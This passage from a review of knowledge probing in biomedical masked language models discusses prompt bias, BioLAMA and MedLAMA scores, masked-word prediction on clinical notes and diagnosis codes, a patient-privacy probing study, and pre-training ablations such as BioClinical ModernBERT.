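A high correlation could simply reflect how common each answer is. If pain is the most common symptom in medical texts, an ideal model should favour "pain" when the disease is hidden and also give that answer for many named diseases. Cao and colleagues tested this explanation on general knowledge by building a set of questions in which every answer to a relation is equally common. The five most common correct answers to each relation covered only 7.8% of these questions on average, but the five answers that the large version of BERT gave most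 often covered 52.2%. Its accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 30.4% on LAMA, where some answers are much more common than others. BioLAMA has no such balanced version, although trimming the most common answers partly balances it.

Prompt bias can also hide knowledge. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) hid the subject of each prompt and subtracted the numbers the model then produced at the blank, just before the output layer, from those it produced with the subject visible. This changed BERT's answer about the religion of Albanians from "Christian", its default for that template, to "Muslim", the answer marked correct in the test. With hand-written prompts, the correction lowered BERT's accuracy on LAMA from 37.1% to 32.4% and raised it on the balanced questions from 20.0% to 24.2%. A similar correction changed the scores of Llama 2, a generative model, in the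 same directions.

### When synonyms make no difference

If a model encodes facts about arthritis, it should give the same answers when the prompt says "joint inflammation" instead. Sung and colleagues made ten copies of their test, replaced each subject with a randomly chosen synonym, and calculated the standard deviation of Acc@5 across the copies. The language models' scores varied less than the search tool's, which might suggest that the models recognise synonyms.

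But a model that answered "pain" to every question would score the same on all ten copies, with a standard deviation of zero. BERT had the smallest variation and also the largest prompt bias, so its scores were probably stable because the subject had little effect on its answers. Another weakness is that the measure compares only total scores, which stay the same if a new name makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

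### What learned prompts add

A hand-written template may not be the best way to get a fact out of a model, so researchers have tried to learn better ones. Sung and colleagues used OptiPrompt, a method from Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. It replaces the words of the template with lists of numbers that need not correspond to any real word. A program adjusts these lists on a set of example facts $D_r$ for each relation $r$, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The aim is to minimise the pre-training loss, averaged over these examples:

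$$-\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r} \log P\big(o \mid t_r(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is a subject, $o$ is the correct answer, and $t_r(s)$ is the learned prompt with the subject inserted. On LAMA, this raised BERT's accuracy from 31.1% with hand-written prompts to 48.6%.

Zhong and colleagues showed that a prompt could learn likely answers from its training examples, as well as better ways to ask, even though the test questions concern different subjects. Without using a language model, always giving the most common answer in the training examples scored 17.3% on LAMA, and a simple classifier that linked words in the subject's name to answers scored 24.6%. Learned prompts even drew some correct answers from a network with random parameters, which cannot contain any facts. Part of the gain still seemed real, because OptiPrompt also did better than earlier methods on the questions that these random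 controls got wrong.

Xu and colleagues found that most of OptiPrompt's lead over hand-written prompts on LAMA came from prompt bias. Correcting for the bias cut the lead from 12.6 percentage points to 1.7. Cao and colleagues give an example of a worse question scoring better. On a test of where people worked, "X was born in ___" scored 40.3%, while "X used to work in ___" scored 11.0%. The first template is about birthplace, but it prompts the model to name places that are common answers in the test.

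The same doubt applies to BioLAMA's learned prompts, and Sung and colleagues did not run a control with a random network. For one relation, the model must name the protein that a chemical causes to undergo phosphorylation, a chemical change that often switches proteins on or off. BioBERT's Acc@1 was 0% with the hand-written prompt and 14.73% with a prompt trained on 206 examples, while Bio-LM, usually the better model, stayed at 0%. A prompt that had learned one common answer could produce BioBERT's gain. The best overall scores on BioLAMA, 7.28% and 18.51%, depend on learned prompts, so they may overstate what Bio-LM learned in pre-training.

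### MedLAMA

*Rewire-then-Probe* introduced a second medical test, MedLAMA, at about the same time. It has 19 UMLS relations with 1,000 questions each, and only 2.6% of its answers are single tokens. It shares no questions with BioLAMA and only one relation, which links a drug to the diseases it may treat. It also covers genes, cell types and the tissue where a disease begins.

Blank-filling almost completely failed on this test. With BioLAMA's procedure, but at most five blanks, Acc@1 was 0.05% for BERT, 0.17% for BioBERT and 0.74% for BlueBERT, a version of BERT further trained on biomedical text. Generative models that wrote their answers token by token also stayed below 1%.

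Giving the models a list of possible answers helped little. Each model ranked all the names in the test by the average log probability of their tokens, so it no longer had to compose a name. BioBERT's Acc@1 rose only to 0.28%, and its first ten guesses included a correct answer 3.03% of the time. The difficulty of producing long names therefore does not fully explain the low scores, although averaging over tokens is a crude way to score a name. MedLAMA's blank-filling tests also left out Bio-LM, the best model on BioLAMA, so one cannot tell from the two sets of scores which test is harder.

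Some of the wrong answers fit the sentence well. One item was a sentence about what a rare lymphoid disorder that can follow a transplant "may have". The recorded answers include swollen lymph nodes and an aggressive course, but BlueBERT's predictions included "manifestations", "relapses" and "features". These words would all be natural in a medical paper, and pre-training rewards a model for predicting words that fit the text.

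### Whether the scores are a lower bound

Researchers who use these tests often reply that a low score shows only the minimum a model knows. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) gives the usual reason, that a relation can be worded in more than one way. A model that fails with one template might succeed with another, so a failure does not prove that the model lacks the fact.

Gaps in the database can also make a score too low. For the MedLAMA paper, a cell biologist graded 150 answers to 15 of the questions. PubMedBERT produced the answers by a different method, in which the model is briefly retrained and then picks from a list. Only 13 answers matched the database, but the biologist accepted 33. For example, PubMedBERT answered that moexipril, a blood-pressure drug, might treat "essential hypertension", the common form of high blood pressure. The biologist accepted this, but the database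 listed only "hypertension". This was a small check by one person, but the 20-answer difference suggests that automatic marking misses many correct answers.

These are good reasons to think that the scores miss some knowledge. But the scores also include some lucky answers, because of prompt bias: the wording of a prompt can lead a model to favour an answer regardless of the subject, and that answer is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues reported that always giving the answer BERT favours when the subject is hidden scored 5.2% on LAMA with hand-written prompts and 16.5% with OptiPrompt. Since bad wording and incomplete databases lower a score and lucky answers raise it, we can't treat the score as a minimum or maximum for what the model knows without knowing the size of each effect.

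### Adding context before the question

In *Context Variance Evaluation of Pretrained Language Models for Prompt-based Biomedical Knowledge Probing*, Yao, Cao and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid relying on a single template by varying the text in front of it. They looked for hospital notes and research articles that mention both the subject and the correct answer of a BioLAMA triple. They cut each text into segments that each name one possible answer, and added the segments to the prompt one at a time.

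Accuracy is of little use in this design, because the added text contains the answer and the model can copy it. Cao and colleagues had already found, for general knowledge, that context helps mainly when it reveals the answer. Yao and colleagues instead tracked how the rank of the target answer changed with each new segment. In their example, the subject is nasal polyp and the target is discoloured nasal discharge. When the next segment mentions nasal stuffiness, another correct symptom, the target moves from second place to first.

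The Understand-Confuse-Misunderstand metric covers only the steps where the new segment names another correct answer. It counts a step as "understand" if the target's rank improves, "confuse" if it stays the same, and "misunderstand" if it gets worse. The shares were 12%, 79% and 9% for BERT, and 33%, 43% and 24% for BioBERT. Yao and colleagues took the higher "understand" scores of biomedical models as a sign that these models know more.

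The "misunderstand" share also rose. When the target's rank changed, it improved 56% of the time for BERT and 57% for BioBERT. By this measure, new medical text changed BioBERT's rankings more often, but the changes were hardly more likely to be improvements. When Yao and colleagues pooled the results from all relations, the two models were again level at 77%, while a version of BlueBERT trained on PubMed and MIMIC-III reached 93%. That is better evidence that medical pre-training helps, although MIMIC-III was also one of the three sources of added text. Another source was a set of outpatient notes that none of the models had been trained on.

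To check for copying, Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing the target with an incorrect answer from the same text. BioBERT's "understand" share fell from 32% to 10%, and its "misunderstand" share rose from 10% to 18%. Simple copying would have produced similar results for correct and incorrect targets, so the models were doing something more, but this need not have involved knowledge of the disease. Nasal discharge and nasal stuffiness often occur together in notes, so mentioning one could make the other more likely even if the model had learned nothing about polyps. The experiment did not change the disease while keeping the surrounding text, which would have separated these explanations.

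The study's accuracy figures without added context are also hard to reconcile with BioLAMA's. It reports an Acc@5 of 63.9% for BioBERT, whereas Sung and colleagues reported 6.09% with hand-written prompts. The study's figures can therefore be compared safely only with each other.

### Natural sentences instead of templates

Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, replaced the templates with 88,666 sentences from PubMed abstracts published after December 2021, by which time the newest biomedical model in their study had already come out. They hid the one chemical or gene named in each sentence. A simple filter removed sentences with words such as "we" or "investigate", because such sentences tend to describe a study instead of stating a fact. The models ranked a list of names instead of composing an answer.

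The 16 models in the study averaged an Acc@1 of 18% for chemicals and 12% for genes in these natural sentences. With BioLAMA's templates, they averaged 1.1% on the Wikidata questions and 0.2% on the CTD questions. Bioformer, a small model trained only on biomedical papers, scored 43% for chemicals and 38% for genes in the natural sentences, compared with 3.7% on Wikidata and 0.6% on CTD with the templates.

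These medical sentences and templates cover different facts, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wording. Two of the general-knowledge tests allow a closer comparison because they pair each template question with a Wikipedia sentence that supports the same fact. Average Acc@1 rose from 2.5% with templates to 9.4% with sentences in one test, and from 11% to 21% in the other.

Shaier and colleagues concluded that natural sentences give a higher lower bound on what a model knows, but some of the gain could come from clues in the sentences. One template reads "Tan Jiexi (born ___)", while the matching sentence adds a day and month, mentions the city of Shenzhen, and says that Tan is a singer-songwriter. A model could use these details to make a better guess without knowing anything about the person. Medical sentences have the same problem. One that asks for a gene says that it encodes the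 amyloid precursor protein and lies on chromosome 21. Naming the gene from that description is a different task from recalling it from a disease name alone.

Natural sentences reduced the repetition of default answers. The results also confirmed BioLAMA's finding that biomedical pre-training helps. PubMedBERT, which earlier blank-filling studies could not include, ranked first on all four medical tests, and the other models trained only on biomedical text always ranked second and third. Lower rankings varied by test. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same design on natural sentences, but not reliably on templates, so a poor template score can partly reflect an unfamiliar form of question.

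### Work since 2025

Later tests of database facts mostly use generative models and other kinds of questions. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) points out that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate what models trained to predict the next token can recall.

*Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest recent equivalent to BioLAMA, a set of 3,000 true-or-false statements built from UMLS triples. Each true statement has three false versions, which replace the object with another of the same type, such as one drug with another. The GPT models tested were right 83% of the time on average, the Claude 3 models 77% and the Llama 3 models 68%. The majority baseline is a problem here too, because three-quarters of the statements are false and always answering "false" would score 75%. Separate scores for true and false statements are more informative.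 The GPT models accepted 69% of the true statements and rejected 88% of the false ones, while the Llama models accepted only 39% of the true ones. All of these models are now well behind the best available, and their scores are not direct evidence about masked language models.

Newer work on masked models has mostly tested them on words hidden in real text. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) reports that its model's first 25 guesses included the hidden token about 88% of the time, and *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) tests whether a medical term hidden in a clinical note can be recovered from the surrounding text alone. No one appears to have run BioLAMA or MedLAMA on newer masked models since Shaier and colleagues reused part of BioLAMA in 2024, so it is unknown whether better encoders would still answer "pain" for so many different diseases.

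## Predicting hidden words in patient records

In BioLAMA and similar tests, researchers choose the facts and word the questions. With patient records, they only hide a word, and the correct answer is whatever the clinician wrote. Models tend to score much higher on these hidden words than on tests like BioLAMA. But many of the hidden words are not medical, and clinical writing is so repetitive that a model can often guess the missing word from the usual phrasing.

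### Pathology reports

Santos, Tariq and colleagues (2022) trained PathologyBERT from scratch on pathologists' reports on tissue samples from Emory University Hospital. They used only the diagnosis section of each report, which averages 42 tokens, and built a vocabulary of about 13,000 tokens from the same text. To test the model, they hid 15% of the tokens in 6,681 breast reports from patients not in the training data.

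According to the paper's text, PathologyBERT's first guess was right for 71% of the hidden tokens, compared with 27% for ClinicalBERT and 38% for BlueBERT. The averages in the paper's table of results by diagnosis differ slightly, at 66%, 29% and 38%, but PathologyBERT is still far ahead.

Some of that lead comes from vocabulary and local phrasing. ClinicalBERT splits "carcinoma" into "car", "cin" and "oma", so the models were predicting different units. In one example, the hidden word in "chronic ___ with regenerative changes" was "gastritis". PathologyBERT gave it a probability of 79%, while BlueBERT's top prediction was "inflammation", at 64%. Gastritis is inflammation of the stomach lining, so BlueBERT's answer was reasonable, but it counted as wrong.

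Repetitive wording probably explains much of PathologyBERT's accuracy. Santos and colleagues repeated the test on held-out reports from the training collection, hiding progressively more of the text. Accuracy was 73% with 15% of the tokens hidden and 74% with 75% hidden, which would leave only about ten visible tokens in a typical report. If the model had relied on the details of each case, hiding most of them should have lowered its accuracy. Santos and colleagues attribute the stable accuracy to recurring patterns, since only about 6,000 tokens appear ten times or more.

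The results by diagnosis support the same conclusion. Accuracy was 60% for ductal carcinoma in situ, a common early breast cancer with 12,003 hidden tokens in the test, and 64% for apocrine carcinoma, a rare cancer with only 32. Across all diagnoses, it ranged from 60% to 76%. Most hidden tokens probably belong to phrases that many reports share regardless of diagnosis, such as "core needle biopsy". Santos and colleagues compared PathologyBERT only with other BERT models, so it is unclear exactly how much these phrases contributed to its accuracy. A simple program that guessed from word counts and neighbouring words would have been a useful baseline.

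Hospital notes contain similar stock passages. Zhang, Liu and Razavian (2020), in *BERT-XML*, trained a model on more than 5 million notes and illustrated its predictions with a checklist in which the patient denies nearly every symptom ("no wheezing, no stridor, no cough"). They took the output as a sign that the model had learned how symptoms are related, but it could equally have learned the usual order of the checklist.

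Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that when a word is split into pieces, a model can guess the hidden pieces from the visible ones. In the notes they studied, an average of 49.2 words per note were missing from BERT's vocabulary, compared with 0.93 for a vocabulary built from the notes. Both problems are reasons to be cautious about any masked-word score on clinical text, including Clinical ModernBERT's.

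### Choosing the hidden disease

Hiding only disease names keeps stock phrases out of the score. Kim and colleagues did this with outpatient notes in Korean and English, using the fine-tuned models described earlier. The models chose each hidden name from a list of 63 diseases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the correct name was a model's first choice, among its first three, or among its first ten.

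| Model | First choice (%) | First three (%) | First ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.26 | 77.47 | 93.40 |
| BioBERT | 59.40 | 80.20 | 95.12 |
| KoBERT, trained on Korean text | 46.20 | 72.02 | 91.54 |
| M-BERT, trained on 104 languages | 61.12 | 81.64 | 95.41 |

Random choice would put the correct disease first 1.6% of the time and among the first ten 16% of the time. A majority baseline would be a fairer comparison, but Kim and colleagues did not report one.

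The high scores for ten choices may show only that the models recognised which hospital department each note came from. There were eight departments, and in a separate task the same four models identified the right one at least 95% of the time. If the 63 diseases were evenly divided among the departments, each would have about eight, so a model that recognised only the department could nearly always include the right disease in its first ten choices. Its first choice would be right only about one time in eight, so the 61% score for first choices is better evidence that the models used details of the individual note.

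Those details may still make the task easier than diagnosis. Doctors often write outpatient notes after they have identified the disease, so the notes mention tests and drugs chosen for that disease. The paper's sample note, from a patient with rheumatoid arthritis, lists an order for an antibody test for the disease (rheumatoid factor) and a prescription for an anti-inflammatory drug. Kim and colleagues also found that many of the hospital's records were copied and pasted from earlier visits, so these clues could recur in later notes.

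BioBERT's earlier training on biomedical papers made little difference here, perhaps because all four models were later pre-trained further on the hospital's own notes. Its first choice was right slightly less often than BERT's. Kim and colleagues attribute M-BERT's lead to the larger number of Korean tokens in its vocabulary. However, BERT and BioBERT treat most Korean words as unknown, and their first-choice accuracy was still within two percentage points of M-BERT's, so the most useful clues were probably in English.

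### Putting a patient's note before the question

Another approach combines real notes with database questions. In *Extracting Biomedical Factual Knowledge Using Pretrained Language Model and Electronic Health Record Context*, Yao, Cao and colleagues (2022) argued that few doctors can list every symptom of every disease, but that doctors can often diagnose a disease from the symptoms in a note. They therefore put part of a patient's note before the question "[disease] has symptoms such as ___". The experiment is closely related to their work on adding context to BioLAMA questions, but here they used only hospital notes and reported accuracy as well as changes in rank.

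The notes came from UMass Memorial Hospital and had separate sections for the patient's complaints and the doctor's assessment. For each disease and symptom in a medical database, Yao and colleagues looked for notes whose assessment named only that disease and whose complaints section mentioned the symptom. As in the BioLAMA experiment, they started with a short passage in which the target was the only symptom, then added other symptoms one at a time until the passage and question together averaged 211 tokens. Only some of the added symptoms were correct for the disease.

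| Model | No passage, Acc@5 | Target symptom only, Acc@5 | Average over all passage lengths, Acc@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.161 | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| BioBERT | 0.289 | 0.517 | 0.382 |
| Bio-LM, PubMed text | 0.243 | 0.462 | 0.338 |
| Bio-LM, PubMed and MIMIC-III text, own vocabulary | 0.273 | 0.336 | 0.233 |

Yao and colleagues concluded that the notes help bring out knowledge already in the model. In their account, the passage narrows the possible answers to the symptoms it mentions, and the model then selects among them using what it learned in pre-training. Scores fall with longer passages because the model hasn't learned every symptom of the disease, so some of the added text acts as noise.

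Copying symptoms from the passage could produce the same pattern. The shortest passage contains one symptom, which is always a correct answer. A program that copied it would score 1.0 without any stored knowledge of the disease, so BioBERT's rise from 0.289 to 0.517 is weak evidence of such knowledge. Longer passages also contain wrong symptoms, and copying those would lower the score as the table shows. In the last row, the average score with a passage is lower than the score without one.

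The authors recognised that a model might copy from the shortest passage, and considered the longer ones a better test. A second table counts the questions whose correct answer moved into or out of the model's first five guesses. Between no passage and the average over all lengths, BioBERT gained a correct answer on 11.8% of questions and lost one on 10.2%. The net gain of 1.6 percentage points is much smaller than the 9.3 points implied by the accuracy scores. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from averaging the passages differently.

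The comparison of correct and wrong symptoms is more informative. Each time a new symptom appeared in the passage, Yao and colleagues recorded how far it moved up the model's list of answers, treating anything below 25th place as 25th. With BioBERT, correct symptoms rose by an average of 12.7 places and wrong ones by 6.1. Knowing about the disease would not make a wrong symptom rise, so the 6.1 places are a rough measure of copying. The other 6.6 places suggest that something besides copying favours the correct symptoms.

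This result may reflect prompt bias instead of knowledge of the disease, since default answers such as "pain" are correct for many diseases. Ordinary BERT, which has no medical training, also raised correct symptoms by 6.6 places and wrong ones by only 2.0. Related symptoms also seem to raise each other's rank. When the passage included a wrong symptom, BioBERT moved other wrong symptoms up by 2.0 places and correct ones down by 1.1. The study did not vary the disease while keeping the passage the same, so, as in the BioLAMA experiment, these shifts could simply reflect which symptoms often occur together.

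Individual cases in the paper also suggest copying. One patient's note recorded no abdominal pain. Adding that part of the note to a question about viral diseases moved "abdominal pain" from 25th place or lower to first, although the note contains only the words and no evidence that viral diseases cause the symptom. In another case, a note recording no fevers moved "fever" down from first place, so the model did not treat denied symptoms consistently.

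Bio-LM's results show that training on more clinical text does not always help. The versions trained on both PubMed and MIMIC-III generally scored lower than those trained on PubMed alone. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because the MIMIC-III notes describe emergencies, while their own notes come from general care.

### General associations and named patients

A model trained on notes might also learn facts about the people in them. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, tested this with MIMIC-III. The database has no real names, so they gave each patient a random one from US records and retrained BERT on the altered notes. They then gave the model sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ___" and ranked possible conditions by how well each fitted the blank.

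Lehman and colleagues measured success with the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a condition the patient has above one the patient doesn't have. Guessing gives 0.5. When the conditions came from diagnosis codes, the standard-sized model scored 0.614 and a larger one 0.654. When software extracted the conditions from the notes, they scored 0.529 and 0.667.

A much simpler method, ranking the conditions by how common they were in the database and using the same order for every patient, did far better, with AUCs of 0.926 and 0.933. This works because a few common conditions account for a large share of diagnoses. If half of all patients have high blood pressure, putting it near the top for everyone will be right for half of them. A model can therefore beat chance on named patients by learning which conditions are common among intensive care patients, without memorizing any individual's record.

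The researchers also made memorising easier by training a model only on sentences that paired a patient's name with one of that patient's conditions. Its AUC for conditions extracted from notes rose to 0.784, still below the 0.933 from frequency alone. For conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, where frequency should help less, the model scored 0.570 and frequency alone scored 0.794.

Lehman and colleagues next trained a small classifier on the model's internal representation of a sentence, using examples of which patients had which conditions. It reached an AUC of 0.917 for diagnosis codes. Using the condition alone, without the patient's name, raised this to 0.932, so the name did not help. Ordinary BERT, which was not trained on the hospital's notes, scored 0.917 with the condition alone. Much of the classifier's information about common conditions must therefore have come from its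 labelled examples. When Lehman and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each condition, so that the condition's overall frequency could not help, most AUCs were close to 0.5.

These results suggest that the model's medical associations come mainly from patterns across many patients, but they do not show that it learned how common each condition is. When the blank had no name or sentence around it, the standard model's ranking of conditions had a correlation of only 0.11 with their frequency in diagnosis codes and 0.22 with their frequency among conditions extracted from notes.

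The results do not rule out memorisation. Only 0.3% of sentences in the original notes contained a surname, and more advanced methods might recover more information. When the researchers had the model generate text, 23.5% of the sentences with both a patient's name and a condition matched that patient's record, compared with 12.2% for ordinary BERT. They could not tell whether the model had memorised those patients' conditions or had produced common ones. They also expected larger models and those that write text from left to right to be more likely to memorise.

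### Diagnosis codes instead of words

Hospitals and clinics also record diagnoses as standard codes, and the same training method works on these. A patient's history becomes a sequence of codes grouped by visit, and the model predicts hidden codes from those before and after. Every hidden item is a medical event, so grammar and spelling no longer matter. Each disease is a single token, which avoids the problem of long disease names.

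In *BEHRT*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) trained such a model on 1.6 million UK patients, using 301 disease codes and the patient's age at each visit. They kept BERT's masking procedure. When their best model gave a disease a probability above 0.5 for a hidden code, it was right about two-thirds of the time (a precision of 0.66). The share of all hidden codes it recovered is a different figure, because precision leaves out cases where no disease passed that threshold.

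Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues (2021) pre-trained *Med-BERT* on a much larger set of records, covering 28 million US patients and about 82,000 codes. They tested how well it predicted disease after fine-tuning and compared it with an identical network that had no pre-training. The AUC for heart failure in people with diabetes was 85.2% with pre-training and 82.8% without. For pancreatic cancer it was 81.7% with pre-training and 75.2% without, and in a separate insurance database 80.0% and 75.9%. Since only the pre-training differed, these gains are good evidence that the model learned something useful about disease from it. Pre-training also included predicting whether patients had ever had a long hospital stay, so the gains may not come entirely from predicting hidden codes.

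Repetition is also a concern here because a code for a chronic disease such as diabetes can appear at many visits, so a model can recover a hidden code by finding the same one elsewhere in the history. Rasmy and colleagues observed that parts of Med-BERT's early layers linked identical codes across visits.

Higher accuracy on hidden codes may also do little to improve clinical predictions. In *CORE-BEHRT*, Odgaard, Klein and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Danish hospital records of diagnoses and medications. A new way of representing the order of events raised its accuracy on hidden codes from 33% to 58%. Most of the gain came from medications, where accuracy rose from 35% to 61%, while for diagnoses it rose only from 20% to 22%. All their changes to the model's design and training together raised the average AUC for predicting death, pain treatment and infection only from 0.797 to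 0.801. They suggested that such predictions are less closely related to filling in hidden codes than language tasks are to filling in hidden words.

Common diseases can inflate these scores, as they did in the tests with named patients. After fine-tuning, BEHRT predicted the diagnoses at a patient's next visit with an AUC of 0.954. Li and colleagues calculated an AUC across diseases for each patient and then averaged over patients, much as Lehman and colleagues did. Measured this way, a fixed list of common conditions scored above 0.92 in MIMIC-III, though the two sets of records are too different to compare directly. BEHRT's lead over two earlier neural networks, which scored 0.921 and 0.942, is more informative than its score alone. Its lead was larger in average precision (0.462 against 0.382 and 0.360), which gives more weight to finding the diseases that actually occur.

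### Recorded codes and actual disease

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what the record contains. Staff assign codes after a visit, often for billing, and Rasmy and colleagues describe the resulting data as "usually incomplete and sometimes erroneous". A person can have a disease for years before seeing a doctor. Odgaard and colleagues point out that many people avoided hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, even with severe conditions, so a code may be missing because the patient did not seek care.

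Researchers' choices also affect the codes. Li and colleagues kept only patients with at least five visits, which probably left out many healthy people, and their 301 categories did not cover all the original codes. In the study of hospital notes, Zhang and colleagues filled gaps in their fine-tuning labels. If a chronic disease appeared twice in a patient's history, they added its code to every record from the first appearance onwards. This is sensible for a lifelong disease, but it also repeats any error a coder made twice in the patient's later records.

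The order of the codes may also reflect administrative decisions. Med-BERT receives the codes for each visit in the order of priority that billers gave them, which Rasmy and colleagues acknowledge may be unreliable. Li and colleagues noted that BEHRT could learn about "practice of care" as well as disease, including how often a patient sees a doctor. Learning such patterns can make predictions more accurate at the hospitals that supplied the data but less reliable where doctors and billers work differently.

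Newer models still use recorded codes as the answers in pre-training. For example, *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) introduced HICD-BERT, an extension of BEHRT that adds information about the broader disease groups each code belongs to. This could help with rare diagnoses but cannot restore those that nobody recorded. Rasmy and colleagues used a stricter definition for their final disease predictions, which could also take account of prescriptions, laboratory results and how often a diagnosis appeared. Med-BERT's pre-training had no such check, so a wrong code counted as a correct answer.

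## Experiments that change the pre-training

Tests on finished models can reveal an association without showing which part of the training produced it. BioLAMA ranked Bio-LM first, then BioBERT, then BERT, but these models differ in vocabulary and training length as well as training text. To separate these causes, researchers can change one part of the pre-training, keep the rest the same and compare the resulting models.

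Most of these studies compare the models after fine-tuning. This is less of a problem than when testing a single model, because if two models are fine-tuned on the same labelled examples, any consistent difference between them must come from pre-training. Fine-tuning can still hide a difference by giving both models knowledge that only one had gained from pre-training. A bigger problem is that many of the studies changed several things at once.

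### Continued training on medical text

ModernBERT is a general-purpose encoder from 2024 that was trained on two trillion tokens of text and computer code. Sounack and colleagues continued its training on 53.5 billion tokens of medical text to make BioClinical ModernBERT. About 50.7 billion of these came from PubMed abstracts and full papers, and 2.8 billion from 20 clinical datasets. The datasets come from several countries, but over 95% of the clinical text is from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, which describe patients at one Boston hospital. Training made three passes over the whole collection, then three more over the clinical part.

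The table shows how it compared with other encoders after fine-tuning. All scores are F1, and each is the median of five runs.

| Model | Chemical–protein interactions | Conditions in hospital notes | Findings in chest X-ray reports | Social history | Names, dates and other identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 89.5 | 26.6 | 94.9 | 55.8 | 74.3 |
| ClinicalBERT | 88.3 | 25.8 | 95.0 | 55.2 | 74.2 |
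| Clinical ModernBERT | 86.9 | 54.9 | 93.7 | 53.8 | 44.4 |
| ModernBERT, standard size | 89.5 | 48.4 | 94.0 | 53.1 | 78.3 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT, standard size | 89.9 | 58.1 | 95.1 | 58.5 | 82.7 |
| ModernBERT, large | 90.2 | 58.3 | 94.4 | 54.8 | 82.1 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT, large | 90.8 | 60.8 | 95.1 | 57.1 | 83.8 |

The largest gain over the older models was in identifying patients' conditions from hospital notes, where BioClinical ModernBERT scored 58.1 and BioBERT 26.6. ModernBERT scored 48.4 without the new medical text, so the medical training added 9.7 points, less than a third of the gap. The rest is probably due in part to the length of the notes, because ModernBERT can read 8,192 tokens at once and BioBERT only 512.

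On the other four tasks, medical training raised the standard-sized model's scores by 0.4 to 5.4 points. The large model gained less, 0.6 to 2.5 points across the five tasks. Without extra medical training, the large model identified patients' conditions about as well as the standard-sized model did with it.

Even the comparison with ModernBERT changes more than the type of text, because BioClinical ModernBERT also trained for longer. A version trained on the same amount of extra general text would have shown how much the longer training mattered. The study does include a version trained in the final phase on another 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical papers instead of the clinical text. It consistently did worse despite training on about six times as many tokens in that phase, which suggests that the type of text mattered more than the amount for these tasks.

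The results are also harder to interpret because BioClinical ModernBERT had probably already read some of the test documents, though without their labels. The notes about patients' conditions come from MIMIC-III, and the social histories come from MTSamples, a collection of medical reports. Both sources are in the pre-training text, and the standard-sized model gained most on these two tasks. It gained only 1.1 points on the chest X-ray reports, which come from a hospital that is not among the listed clinical sources. But it also gained only 0.4 points on the chemical–protein task, even though that task uses PubMed abstracts, which are also in the pre-training text.

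The last column of the table shows that a model also learns features of its training text unrelated to medicine. MIMIC replaces patients' names with placeholders, so its hospital notes contain few names for a model to learn from. Clinical ModernBERT, whose hospital notes all came from MIMIC-IV, scored 44.4 at finding names and other identifiers, far below ModernBERT's 78.3. Sounack and colleagues trained their model partly on datasets with realistic invented names, which may be why it did not have this problem. In a similar test by Michalopoulos and colleagues, ordinary BERT did slightly better than three medical models. Training on notes can also shift a model's predictions about patients' gender.

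### Choosing which words to hide

Random masking often hides words with little medical content, such as "the" or "with". *Clinical ModernBERT* describes token-aware masking, which concentrates on medical terms such as drug names and procedure codes. The share of hidden tokens fell gradually from 30% to 15% during training. To test these choices, the researchers trained one version without token-aware masking and another with a masking rate of 15%, as in BERT. The table gives the percentage of hidden tokens that each version recovered.

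| Version | First guess (%) | First five (%) | First ten (%) | First 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.31 | 79.67 | 83.33 | 88.10 |
| Without token-aware masking | 48.84 | 53.01 | 56.10 | 58.79 |
| 15% masking | 58.22 | 73.87 | 76.90 | 80.57 |

Token-aware masking raised first-guess accuracy by 14 points, and the higher starting rate raised it by 5. But the models are trained to predict hidden tokens, so training on drug names should improve their predictions of those names, whether or not they have learned more about what the drugs do. The comparison is also fair only if all three versions were tested on the same hidden tokens, which the paper's main text does not specify. The researchers did not compare the three versions on any clinical task.

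Clinical ModernBERT's results on clinical tasks are mixed. In its own paper, it beat ModernBERT on every test, in one case by 25 points. When Sounack and colleagues tested both models, Clinical ModernBERT did better on patients' conditions and slightly better on social history, but worse on the other three tasks. These results don't isolate the effect of token-aware masking, because Clinical ModernBERT also trained on papers, hospital notes and written descriptions of diagnosis codes that ModernBERT's developers had not used in the same way.

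Sounack and colleagues also tested the masking rate and found that 15% worked better than 30% in the final phase of training. This does not contradict the table above, since they measured performance on clinical tasks after fine-tuning, not accuracy on hidden tokens, and both models finished training at 15%.

The best masking rate may depend on the task. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, compared rates from 20% to 50% on general English and found that none was best overall. For their smallest models, increasing the rate from 20% to 50% lowered the average score on question answering from 51.7 to 48.7 but raised it on document search from 74.7 to 77.0.

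### Recovering a disease name from a description

*Infusing Disease Knowledge into BERT for Health Question Answering* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) argues that random masking is a poor way to learn about diseases. A passage on the symptoms of COVID-19 may never mention the disease by name, and if it does, random masking may not hide the name. The researchers therefore designed a short extra training stage that always hides the name.

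They took a list of 5,853 diseases and collected 14,617 passages about them from Wikipedia. Each passage came from a section on one aspect of a disease, such as its symptoms, diagnosis or treatment. A program put a question in front of the passage, such as "What is the diagnosis of COVID-19?", and hid both "diagnosis" and "COVID-19". The model had to recover the hidden words from the passage by minimising this loss:

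$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid \text{passage}) \;-\; \log P(a \mid \text{passage}) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t}$$

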